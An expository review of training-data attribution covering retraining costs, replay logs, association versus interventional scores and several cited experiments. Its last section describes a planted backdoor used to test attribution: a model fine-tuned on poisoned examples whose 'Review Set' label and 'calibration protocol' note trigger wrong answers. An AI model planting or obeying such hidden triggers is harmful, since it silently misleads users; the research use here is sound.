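# Estimating the Effect of Removing or Reweighting Training Data Without Retraining

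## What a training run is and what its log records

Training-data attribution scores training examples for their part in a machine-learning model's behaviour. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, break any such score into three choices: the behaviour to explain, the training entity to credit (a word fragment, an example, a group of examples or a whole source of text), and the measure of influence that connects them. Some measures only identify data that resembles the behaviour, while others predict how the behaviour would differ if a developer had removed or reweighted the data. These predictions are hard to check because the direct test is to retrain the model. How much anyone can learn without retraining depends on what training does and on what the developers recorded while it ran.

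### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large language model has billions. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how, at each step, a program called a data loader supplies a batch of examples and the training code computes the loss on them. The code then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate. Data order matters because the code computes each gradient at the parameters produced by earlier batches. A random seed, the number that starts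 a pseudo-random generator, usually determines both the initial parameters and how the data is shuffled.

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a parameter update. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs only the current gradient. Adam, a common choice for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. These averages are the optimiser state, and two models with equal parameters but different optimiser states will generally have different parameters after the next step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at some step, and sometimes includes the optimiser state.

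Language models usually go through several stages of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

### Data weights and the cost of asking

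In the notation of *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), each example i in the training pool has a data weight w_i that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is normal, 0 removes the example, and 2 makes it count double. The full list of weights is w. The learning algorithm turns w into a trained model, and a measurement turns that model into a single number, such as its loss on a sample answer. The function f combines these two steps, so f(w) is the measurement for the model trained with weights w.

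For plain gradient descent, one step of training at weights w is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η_t · Σ w_i ∇ℓ(z_i; θ_t), summed over the examples i in batch t,

where θ_t stands for the parameters at step t, η_t for the learning rate, and ∇ℓ(z_i; θ_t) for the gradient of the loss on example z_i. The weight w_i enters the sum only at steps whose batch contains example i. It still affects everything afterwards, because a change at one step shifts the parameters at which the code computes every later gradient.

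A developer who has trained a model with every weight equal to 1 (w = 1) can measure f at that w directly. The central question is whether the developer can also use that run to determine f at a new w. In simple cases such as linear regression, f has a closed formula, so there is no need to fit the model again. Deep networks have no such formula, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that evaluating f(w) generally requires retraining.

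Retraining the model for each question is too expensive. Leave-one-out retraining, which drops one example at a time, needs as many new runs as there are examples. A single run of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put the cost at $2.75 million. The largest companies spend far more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of its released models in 2024.

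One workaround is to test several changes to the data in the same run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with ten experimental changes to its data, and used the original model as the baseline. This cuts the compute per experiment to a tenth if the experiments do not interfere with one another. But researchers have to choose the experiments before training starts, and many questions about a model's behaviour come up only after someone sees it misbehave.

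### Estimand, estimator and identification

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, which is the quantity they want to know, from the estimator, which is a rule for calculating a value from observed data. The resulting value is the estimate. The online text *5.7 Estimand, estimator and estimation* gives an example in which the estimand is the mean age of the Swiss population and the estimator is the formula for the average age in a sample.

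Whether a quantity is identified is separate from how good its estimator is. The lecture notes *Identification, Estimation and Inference* call a quantity identified if the distribution of the data and the assumptions of the model determine it uniquely. Suppose a pollster reaches only Swiss residents who answer the telephone on weekday mornings. More calls will give a more precise estimate of the mean age of those people, but they won't determine the mean age of the whole population, because they carry no information about everyone who was out. If the pollster assumes that the people who were out have the same average age, the population mean is identified, though the assumption may be false.

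In attribution, the estimand might be f(w) − f(1), where w sets one document's weight to 0 and keeps every other weight at 1. An estimator is a calculation on the records of the finished run. The effect is identified if only one value of it is compatible with those records and the stated assumptions. Causal graphs, which show which quantities affect which others, are one way to set out the assumptions. The contents of the records vary a great deal between models.

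### The final model only

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish three situations: the analyst can rerun the training algorithm, has checkpoints and details such as learning rates, or has only the final model. Someone who downloads a model that another organisation trained is usually in the third situation. Wei and colleagues assume that this person has the training data.

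The final model and the training data are not enough to determine the effect of removing an example, as a model with one parameter shows. Suppose the training set is a single example with loss ½(θ − 4)². Run A starts at θ = 0 and takes one step with learning rate 1/2, which brings it to θ = 2. Run B starts at θ = 1 and takes one step with learning rate 1/3, which also brings it to θ = 2. Without the example, neither run would have moved, so removing it changes the final parameter from 2 to 0 in run A and from 2 to 1 in run B, even though both runs have the same data and final model.

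Wei and colleagues accept this limit and instead measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, rather than how much the example contributed during training. Their reference method is to train two copies of the final model further, one on the full dataset and one on the dataset without example i, and compare their outputs. The run on the full dataset serves as a baseline, because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum of the loss and would change with further training even if no example were removed. Averaging over many random data orders reduces the noise from any one order.

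Further training takes a lot of compute, so Wei and colleagues tested how well less demanding formulas reproduce its results on tabular, image and text models, using 100 random orders. Scores based on the dot product of two gradients matched the results well at first on some datasets, but less and less as the further training went on. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a small weight change from derivatives at the final model, stayed accurate for longer but never matched the results as closely as the gradient scores did at their best. Agreement was much lower on the image and text models than on the tabular ones. So there is no reliable way yet to answer the substitute question with little compute either, and a good answer to it would still leave the original f(w) unknown.

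Outsiders often lack access even to the final model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, list cases in which an outsider knows only the type of architecture, can only send queries, or has neither kind of access, though they too assume that the training data is available. They propose that the outsider train a proxy model on the same data and compute the scores on that. They graded the scores by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. When the target was an image classifier called ResNet-9, a proxy with the same architecture reached about 0.32, and a deeper version of the same design reached 0.277. ResNet-18, a different design of nearly the same size as the deeper version, reached only 0.099. Training the proxy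 to imitate the target's outputs made little difference.

We can learn little about any one trained model from these correlations. Zhang and colleagues note that the LDS measures how well scores predict the results of a training procedure, including its randomness, so it cannot test whether the scores explain a particular checkpoint. They also found that scores computed on the language model GPT-2 before fine-tuning did slightly better (0.182) than scores computed afterward (0.161). Because the scores work at least as well when computed before the run, their accuracy cannot depend much on what happened during it.

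### The data and some checkpoints

Pythia, a family of language models built for research on training, has a much fuller record. *Pythia* (2023) came with public data, public checkpoints and a script that reproduces the data loader, so researchers can read out the contents of every batch. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists as steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.

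With such a record, an analyst can find the step at which the model met a given text and compute the gradient of that text at nearby saved parameters. In the one-parameter example, the starting checkpoint would be enough. Real runs save checkpoints much further apart. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences per batch, and more than a million sequences pass between one late checkpoint and the next. The parameters at the steps in between are missing, so the analyst has to make assumptions about them. The checkpoints also all come from the run at w = 1, so they don't directly show the parameters that training would have produced at other weights.

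Published records can be wrong. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) omits the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from its results because the model's checkpoints may not match the recorded data order. An analyst who relied on that record might compute gradients for batches the model did not receive at those steps.

A log can hold gradients as well as parameters. Many attribution methods compute a gradient for every example after training, which takes one or two extra passes over the whole training set. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a tool that instead saves compressed gradients during training, when they are being computed anyway. This saves a good deal of computation, although the stored gradients still describe only the path that training took.

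### A record that allows exact re-execution

*MathaMAGICal* (2026), following Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes the initial parameters and the data order and treats the model's output as a function of the data weights alone. But data, code and seed are not a complete record of a training run on ordinary hardware. Computers round after almost every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware. These small differences then affect every later step.

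Several recent attempts to repeat a run have met this problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the pre-training of a 150-million-parameter model with exactly the original starting parameters and data order. The resulting model differed from the released one, and two of the paper's own reruns differed from each other by the same order of magnitude. *TabOmics* (2026) did not fix one of the programming language's own random seeds, so some of its synthetic training data cannot be regenerated. Software frameworks offer a deterministic mode, but *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that training in this mode diverges from training in the default mode from the first steps, so turning it on later does not reproduce a run made without it.

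Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, describes a log detailed enough to replay a training run. For each small batch, it records the ordered identifiers of the examples, a seed, the learning rate, the optimiser step and a mark for when the accumulated gradient is applied. The replay starts from a checkpoint that includes the optimiser state, and uses the same hardware and software as the original run. Abdullah X logged further training of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on one processor, then replayed the run without a random 5% of the examples. The result matched a separately executed run with the same removal in every parameter and in the optimiser state. The log took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

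The same work shows that the phrase "the model trained without these examples" is ambiguous. The replay kept each removed example's place in its batch and gave it weight 0, much as the formula for f(w) does. Another way to train without those examples is to repack the remaining ones into new batches. On a smaller Pythia model, repacking led to different parameters in all four deletions tested, so anyone defining the estimand has to specify which procedure they mean.

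The replay was exact but took almost as long as the original run, 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183. A replay must begin before the first removed example, and a random 5% of the examples nearly always includes a very early one. Abdullah X calculates that removing m examples scattered at random through a single pass over the data requires replaying about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half the run for one removal and 95% for twenty.

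In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended exact re-execution to the whole pre-training of a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, derived all randomness from one seed and released a checkpoint every 100 steps. This made training about five times slower than with standard software. Anyone can now re-execute a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating all 80,957 steps on one machine is infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people each check a few.

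The work can be divided this way only for the original run, whose stored checkpoints supply the parameters an auditor needs to start in the middle. At a new w, every stored checkpoint after the first affected batch belongs to the wrong run, so the steps have to run in order from that batch to the end. A record of this quality identifies f(w) for the run in question, but replay can take as much compute as training did. Any method that uses less compute has to approximate the replay, which requires further assumptions.

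## Data that goes with a behaviour and data that causes it

Approximating a replay of the training run is hard, so many attribution methods compute association scores instead. An association score measures how closely an example resembles or goes with a behaviour. It does not estimate what would happen if a developer removed the example, though people easily mistake it for such an estimate. The scores are still useful, and analysts can compute them without a log of the training run and, in some cases, without the model.

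### The main kinds of association score

Text retrieval compares words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, doesn't need a word-for-word passage. It scores a document by adding up a contribution from each query word the document contains. Rare words contribute more than common ones, repeats of a word contribute less and less, and the formula lowers the scores of long documents.

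*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared BM25, a text-retrieval formula, with gradient methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a given fact, even though it doesn't use the model. Of the methods tested, the gradient method TrackStar was best at finding passages that influence the model's predictions, and some of these passages did not state the fact.

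Embedding similarity can find paraphrases that share few words with the answer. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If r(x) is the embedding of the model's answer and r(d) is the embedding of a training document, a common score is the cosine similarity

r(x) · r(d) / (|r(x)| |r(d)|),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The embeddings can come from a separate network or from the internal activations of the model under study. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the model's own embeddings and labels the result "Similarity not causation", because a claim about influence would require approximating what retraining would do.

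Projection on a probe direction scores documents for a property, such as flattery, instead of for their effect on a particular answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect the property from a model's activations. A linear probe defines a direction v along which the property increases, and a document with activations h(d) gets the score v · h(d). Ranking every document takes one pass of the model over the dataset, so projection is a practical way to choose candidates for a removal experiment. But an essay that warns against flattery and quotes many examples of it may also score highly, even if training on that essay makes the model less flattering.

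The choice of property also matters for gradient methods. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites an experiment by Kowal and colleagues in which influence scores computed from the loss on sample answers mostly identified examples that shared generic concepts with the question. Scores computed from a measure of the concept itself identified the target trait more directly.

Different kinds of score rank training documents quite differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that use word overlap, embeddings, internal states or gradients, across five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Rankings correlated moderately when methods used the same source of information. When the sources differed, the correlation was weak and varied with the task. The choice of method therefore largely determines which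 documents an analyst reads. To find out which ranking, if any, puts the documents that affect the behaviour at the top, someone has to change the training data, because low agreement between rankings doesn't show which one is right.

### The interventional effect, and two senses of "predictive"

The interventional effect is the change in a behaviour when someone removes, reweights or rewrites training data. For removing a set of documents, it is f(w) − f(1), where w gives every document in the set a weight of 0. An association score depends on the document, the behaviour and perhaps the finished model. The interventional effect also depends on the learning algorithm and the rest of the training set, so the same document can have a large effect in one dataset and none in another. Influence functions and other gradient methods only approximate this effect, and their rankings need the same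 tests as any others.

The word "predictive" causes confusion because researchers use it for both association and causation. In ordinary statistics, a quantity is predictive if knowing it improves a guess about something else. A barometer predicts rain, although turning its needle by hand will not make it rain. Association scores can be predictive in the same way. Ilyas and Engstrom use "predictive data attribution" to mean an explicit function, fast to compute, that approximates f(w) for new data weights w. Such a function predicts the result of retraining, so it estimates the effect of an intervention on the data.

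*Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, also uses "predictive" this way and links it to the classical problem of refitting a statistical model with new weights. Cherian's reading-group slides, *Data Attribution*, use the term the same way, listing influence functions as predictive and the generation of citations as "corroborative". A corroborative source supports a statement, whether or not the model was trained on it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) contrasts corroborative attribution with contributive attribution, which looks for the training data behind an output. The terms "association" and "interventional" avoid the ambiguity of "predictive".

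### Ten copies of one fact

Suppose ten training documents state the same fact in the same words, and a model answers a question about that fact correctly if it trained on at least one of them. Any score computed from the text gives all ten documents the same high value, but removing any one of them doesn't change the answer. The ten individual effects add up to zero, even though the model stops answering correctly when all ten are removed. In real models, repetition usually strengthens memory, so removing one copy can have some effect, but the effect of removing a group still need not equal the sum of the individual effects.

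Data Shapley, a method from game theory, divides the credit differently. It averages what each example adds across all the orders in which the examples could join the training set. A copy adds something only if it is the first of the ten to join, so each gets one tenth of the credit. This may be a fair way to divide a payment, but the score does not measure the effect of removing one copy.

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT's computer science laboratory measured how often removing a single training image matters in diffusion models. These models produce an image by removing noise step by step. Dai and Gifford built ensembles of many separately trained models and averaged the models' outputs. They assigned each training image to its own combination of models. To remove an image, they switched off every model that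 had trained on it, and the assignment guaranteed that every other image still had at least one active model trained on it. They then generated the picture again from the same random noise. The new picture could carry no influence from the removed image, and making it required no retraining.

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford recorded the largest change that any single removal produced. Across 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, the average largest change shrank as the training set grew. A power law fitted the decline well for pixel differences (R² = 0.85) and less well for differences in meaning (R² = 0.59). The decline also appeared when a removal covered every image of one person or every work by one artist. It might have occurred because a single image makes up a smaller fraction of a larger dataset. To test this, they divided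 a collection of handwritten digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out the same fraction at every size, and the decline persisted.

They also tested attribution by resemblance. They matched each generated picture to the most similar training image, removed that image, and generated the picture again. If the new picture still matched the removed image best, the removed image could not have caused the resemblance. Removing an unrelated image can also change the best match by chance, so they divided the share of matches that survived removing the matched image by the share that survived removing a random one. If those shares are 60% and 80%, for example, the false attribution rate is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

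This rate rose with the size of the training set. With 1,336 artworks, one generated picture most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing all of Campin's work from the training set changed the generated picture considerably. With 50,000 artworks, another generated picture most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work left it nearly the same.

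The ensembles are an unusual design, and averaging many components could itself reduce the effect of one image. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and found the same kind of decline. No comparable check exists for larger sets, and the largest ensemble was trained on far fewer images than the roughly one billion used to train some commercial models.

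Dai and Gifford conjecture that this happens because many images carry the same features, so no single image is necessary. If so, removing duplicates from a training set would make outputs easier to attribute. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary from the image-licensing trade, adds that deleting one file does not remove a famous work from a large dataset, which contains other reproductions of it.

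Training images can together cause an output even when removing any one of them would not change it. Similarly, if two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, neither was necessary, but together they broke it. In the WebWire press release *When AI art has no author*, Dai argues that if removing each piece of data in turn changes nothing, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. Dai is right about individual pieces, but Dai and Gifford accept that their findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups.

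Some attribution methods also become less accurate on language models when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so that the documents stating a fact were its only possible source. They measured what share of a fact's N documents appeared among a method's N highest-ranked documents. As N rose from 1 to 50 in one task, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a gradient method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, stayed accurate because each fact had a distinctive name. Adding irrelevant documents in the format of the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

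Part of the problem comes from the usual language-model loss, whose gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If p is 0.99, this factor is 0.01, so a token that states the fact may contribute almost nothing to the score because the model has learned it well. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Dropping the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate benchmark that involves retraining the model.

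However, the share of documents found measures how well a method locates sources. If 50 documents are interchangeable, a method that correctly predicted the effect of removing each one might score them all near zero.

### Two kinds of document that always arrive together

Suppose that a company buys training data in bundles, each containing one batch of coding problems and one batch of chat transcripts, and that models trained on more bundles flatter their users more. If a is the effect of a batch of coding problems, b is the effect of a batch of transcripts, and the effects add up, then n bundles change the behaviour by (a + b)n. A developer can estimate a + b from past purchases, but not a or b separately. Even if a is zero, the coding problems correlate with flattery as strongly as the transcripts do. In that case the purchase is a confounder, because it brings in the coding problems and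 also causes the flattery through the transcripts. The developer can estimate a by removing only the coding problems and measuring how much the flattery changes.

The same difficulty arises with labels that describe where data came from. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its training data was 5,000 artificial classification tasks from a generator that records how it made each one, including whether it added missing values or a shortcut (a misleading feature that happens to go with the right answer). A task can have several of these mechanisms at once, so if shortcut tasks are common among the highest-scoring tasks, the cause could be another mechanism that tends to occur alongside shortcuts.

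Bouadi and colleagues scored the tasks with four methods, removed the highest-scoring ones, and retrained from scratch with the same number of updates. They tested the models on 22 real datasets and measured performance by ROC-AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Removing the top 5% of tasks by influence function lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average (standard deviation 0.004 over four random sets), and removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003.

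To reduce the problem of mechanisms that occur together, they also ran a comparison using only the shortcut tasks. They removed either the highest-scoring shortcut tasks or the same number of random ones, and measured the model's performance on a test with shortcuts. Since every removed task contained a shortcut, the shortcut label alone could not explain a difference between the two removals.

| Method | Frequency of the matching mechanism in the top 5%, relative to all tasks | Extra loss from removing the top 10%, compared with random tasks | Extra loss from removing top shortcut tasks, compared with random shortcut tasks |
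|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1.60 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| TracIn (gradients at several checkpoints) | 1.81 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 1.10 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Representation similarity | 1.00 | −0.005 | −0.002 |

TracIn best identified tasks with the right label, while influence functions best identified tasks whose removal did harm. The gap between the two methods is small given how much random removals varied on the main test. Stronger evidence of the difference is that influence scores passed the removal test even though they separated tasks by mechanism only slightly better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.55 to 0.62). Representation similarity did worse than random selection in both removal tests.

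The comparison within shortcut tasks does not fully solve the original problem, because those tasks can still differ in their other mechanisms, as Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge. Results for other pairs of behaviour and mechanism were mixed or inconclusive.

### Text that does not look relevant

Association scores can also miss data that matters. The clearest evidence comes from grammar, where researchers can specify in advance which sentences are directly relevant. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five 67-million-parameter language models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the models on 15 points of grammar using sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

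For each point of grammar, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences. Accuracy on the pairs changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they used a behaviour surrogate, a smooth loss that falls as the model's preference for the grammatical sentence grows. They then used hand-written rules to exclude every sentence that directly contained the construction, and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data.

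One test concerned whether "themselves" or "itself" agrees with a subject that contains a relative clause, such as "patients who can sell some couch". The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has no relative clause, but it was among the most influential remaining sentences for all five models.

Dai and colleagues removed the influential sentences and retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they did the same with equally large groups of random sentences of similar length and word frequency, of sentences with the highest BM25 scores and, where there were enough, of sentences that directly contained the construction. In total they retrained 270 models. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 points of grammar and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged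 from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the BM25 group, so shared vocabulary was a poor guide to which sentences affected accuracy most.

These sentences mattered mainly for the point of grammar they were chosen for. Removing the group chosen for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while removing a group chosen for another lowered it by a median of only 0.3. Dai and colleagues also looked for what the influential sentences had in common. Their vocabulary overlapped with that of the test pairs only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much as the vocabulary of random sentences did. For the 11 points of grammar that allowed a comparison, the influential sentences met the structural conditions in the rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

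Removing 60,000 directly relevant sentences did less damage than removing the influential ones. This comparison was possible for only five points of grammar, and the removal left 13% to 87% of the direct evidence in place. The remaining sentences may have been enough for the model to learn the construction, as with the ten copies.

The hand-written rules also let some direct evidence through. For example, "those products" shows agreement between a determiner and a noun, but it passed the filter because "products" was not on the rule's list of nouns. Nobody checked a sample by hand to see how often this happened. The largest losses also tended to occur on grammar points where the original models were weak. On one of these, they scored 55%, barely better than guessing, so some of the loss may reflect fragile patterns more than knowledge of grammar.

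### Text retrieval and gradients compared by retraining

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used retraining to compare BM25, an embedding method called Gecko, TrackStar and their own gradient method, DABGO. DABGO takes two copies of the finished model and trains one for ten steps to make a generated text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. It gives the highest scores to the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. This relies on the assumption that influence is roughly symmetrical, so if learning the output changes the loss on a passage, learning the passage also affected the output.

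In a test comparing DABGO with other methods, a small model was trained on books from Project Gutenberg and used to generate text. The model was then retrained without the 20, 50 or 100 passages each method ranked highest. Loss on the generated text rose most when DABGO's passages were removed. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four generated texts, too few to establish a general ranking of the methods.

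A less demanding test on more texts suggests that gradient methods have no general advantage. Berdoz and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on the passages each method chose, then measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia, BM25's top passage changed the probability by 159%, DABGO's by 134% and TrackStar's by only 4%. For the books, where matching the style matters more, 20 random passages changed it by 43%. The top 20 passages changed it by 104% for BM25, 259% for Gecko, 471% for DABGO and 61% for TrackStar.

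This one-step test can favour shared wording, because training on a passage makes its words more likely regardless of how the passage affected the original run. Even so, *LoRIF* (2026) applied a similar test to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that examples chosen by representation similarity looked relevant to the question but raised the probability of the answer less than examples chosen by gradient methods.

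Shared wording also helps explain why BM25 does so well in tests of tracing facts to training documents. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted the labels in its training data in a consistent way, so that word overlap no longer revealed the relevant documents. Gradient methods then did better than both BM25 and representation similarity.

Larger comparisons by retraining take a lot of computation. The grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues took about 5,700 H100 GPU-hours, even though their models had less than a hundredth as many parameters as the OLMo model in *LoRIF*.

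## Defining the effect of a data change and measuring it by retraining

Retraining directly tests a data change, but each retrained model tests only one precisely defined effect. The phrase "the influence of this example on the model" does not specify which behaviour to measure, how to change the data, or how to train a new model on the changed data. Two researchers who make different choices can both retrain correctly and still rank the same examples differently.

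### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, combine the three choices into a specification S = (B, P, T). B is the behaviour, expressed as a number. It can be the behaviour of interest itself, such as how often the model gives a wrong answer, or a behaviour surrogate such as a loss. P is the intervention on a training example, such as removing it, giving it more weight or rewriting its response. T is the process that produces the new model, such as full retraining or a single further gradient step. For a question q and a training example k, the estimand is

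I_S(q, k) = E[B(q; θ_k) − B(q; θ_D)],

where θ_D is the model trained on the original data and θ_k is the model that T produces after the intervention on example k. The E is an average over any randomness in training or measurement. If P is removal and T is retraining, this is the interventional effect f(w) − f(1), averaged over that randomness.

Suppose a developer suspects that one essay makes a model flatter its users. B could be the probability of a particular flattering reply, or the share of replies that a judge considers flattering. P could be deleting the essay or replacing it with another of the same length. T could be retraining from the beginning or continuing from the last checkpoint. Each combination of these choices defines a different effect, and the effects can differ in sign.

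Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish interventions in a similar way. Removing a document changes its data weight from 1 to 0. They define reweighting as the rate of change for a very small adjustment of the weight. Replacing one mixture of data with another also adds new text, which has its own effects. They conclude that an estimate for one of these actions does not justify taking another.

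Most attribution methods come with a specification built in, though their users may not notice it. Li and colleagues list the following.

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | A linear readout of the question's features | Add an artificial loss | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the question | Add weight to the example | One gradient step |
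| Methods that follow the training path, such as TracIn | Loss on the question | Add weight to the example | Contributions added up along the path |
| Influence functions | Loss on the question | Add a tiny amount of weight | Re-optimisation near the finished model |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any chosen behaviour | Remove the example | Retraining |

Even feature similarity, an association score, exactly measures the effect of some intervention. If we freeze the model's features φ, add a linear readout v · φ(x), and take one gradient step of size η to raise the readout on training example x_k, then v becomes v + ηφ(x_k). The readout on question q therefore changes by exactly η φ(q) · φ(x_k), which is the similarity score times a constant. But this step doesn't use the example's label or change the rest of the network, so few people who ask about influence want to know its effect.

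### Different questions and inaccurate answers

Li and colleagues distinguish two reasons why methods disagree. The first is specification mismatch, where the methods estimate different quantities, so their rankings can both be correct. The second is approximation error, the gap between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to match. If two methods share a specification and still disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

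To measure mismatch without approximation error, they used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which has a single best solution and is simple enough for exact calculation. They trained it on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They then ranked 1,000 training images by their effect on each of 1,000 test images, changing one part of the specification at a time.

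They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.771 means two rankings put about 89% of all pairs of examples in the same order. In the table below, a logit is the raw score the model gives to a class. The hard margin is a class's logit minus the highest competing logit, while the soft margin takes all the competing classes into account.

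| Part changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 |
| Intervention | Removal and added weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Intervention | Removal and added weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| Intervention | Removal and added weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
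| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.384 |

When each intervention leads to one definite model, the loss and the soft margin give the same ranking, once the sign is adjusted, because one always rises as the other falls. With random training, ranking examples by their average effect on the loss can give a different order than ranking them by their average effect on the margin.

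The difference between removal and reweighting depends heavily on the size of the reweighting. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as is usual, each image normally has a weight of 0.00005. The smallest added weight is then a fifth of a normal one, and the largest is equal to 2,000 extra copies of the image. For this model, removal and a modest reweighting rank the images in almost the same order, but the rankings differ more as the reweighting becomes extreme. Even with the smallest added weight, the two effects had the same sign for only 78% of the images, so a nearly perfect ranking can still leave it unclear whether many of the images help or harm.

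Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. τ between removal and added weight was close to zero (−0.052 and 0.060 for two amounts of weight). The signs agreed for only 5% and 11% of examples, far below the 50% expected by chance. One possible cause is that both calculations optimised the finished network further, which may shift the loss even if no example is removed or reweighted. If the comparison then reverses the sign for removal, a shift in the same direction in both calculations looks like opposite effects. The baseline run that Wei and colleagues use for further training guards against this. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weaker evidence than the FashionMNIST result of a real difference between the interventions.

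They also held the specification fixed and compared quick approximations with exact answers. The approximations became less accurate as the step or the added weight grew, because they extrapolate linearly from the original model. Only the approximation of the logit after one gradient step stayed accurate, because a logit in this model is a linear function of the parameters.

### A backdoor and a check by retraining

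Nobody can compute the exact effect of every training example in a large language model, so Li and colleagues planted a behaviour with a known cause. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 school science questions. In 500 poisoned examples, the question had the label "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 examples had the same kind of note but the label "Practice Set", and their answers were right. The other 4,000 had no note. The model learned to answer 81% of new questions wrongly when they had both the "Review Set" label and the note, and stayed about 94% accurate when either was missing.

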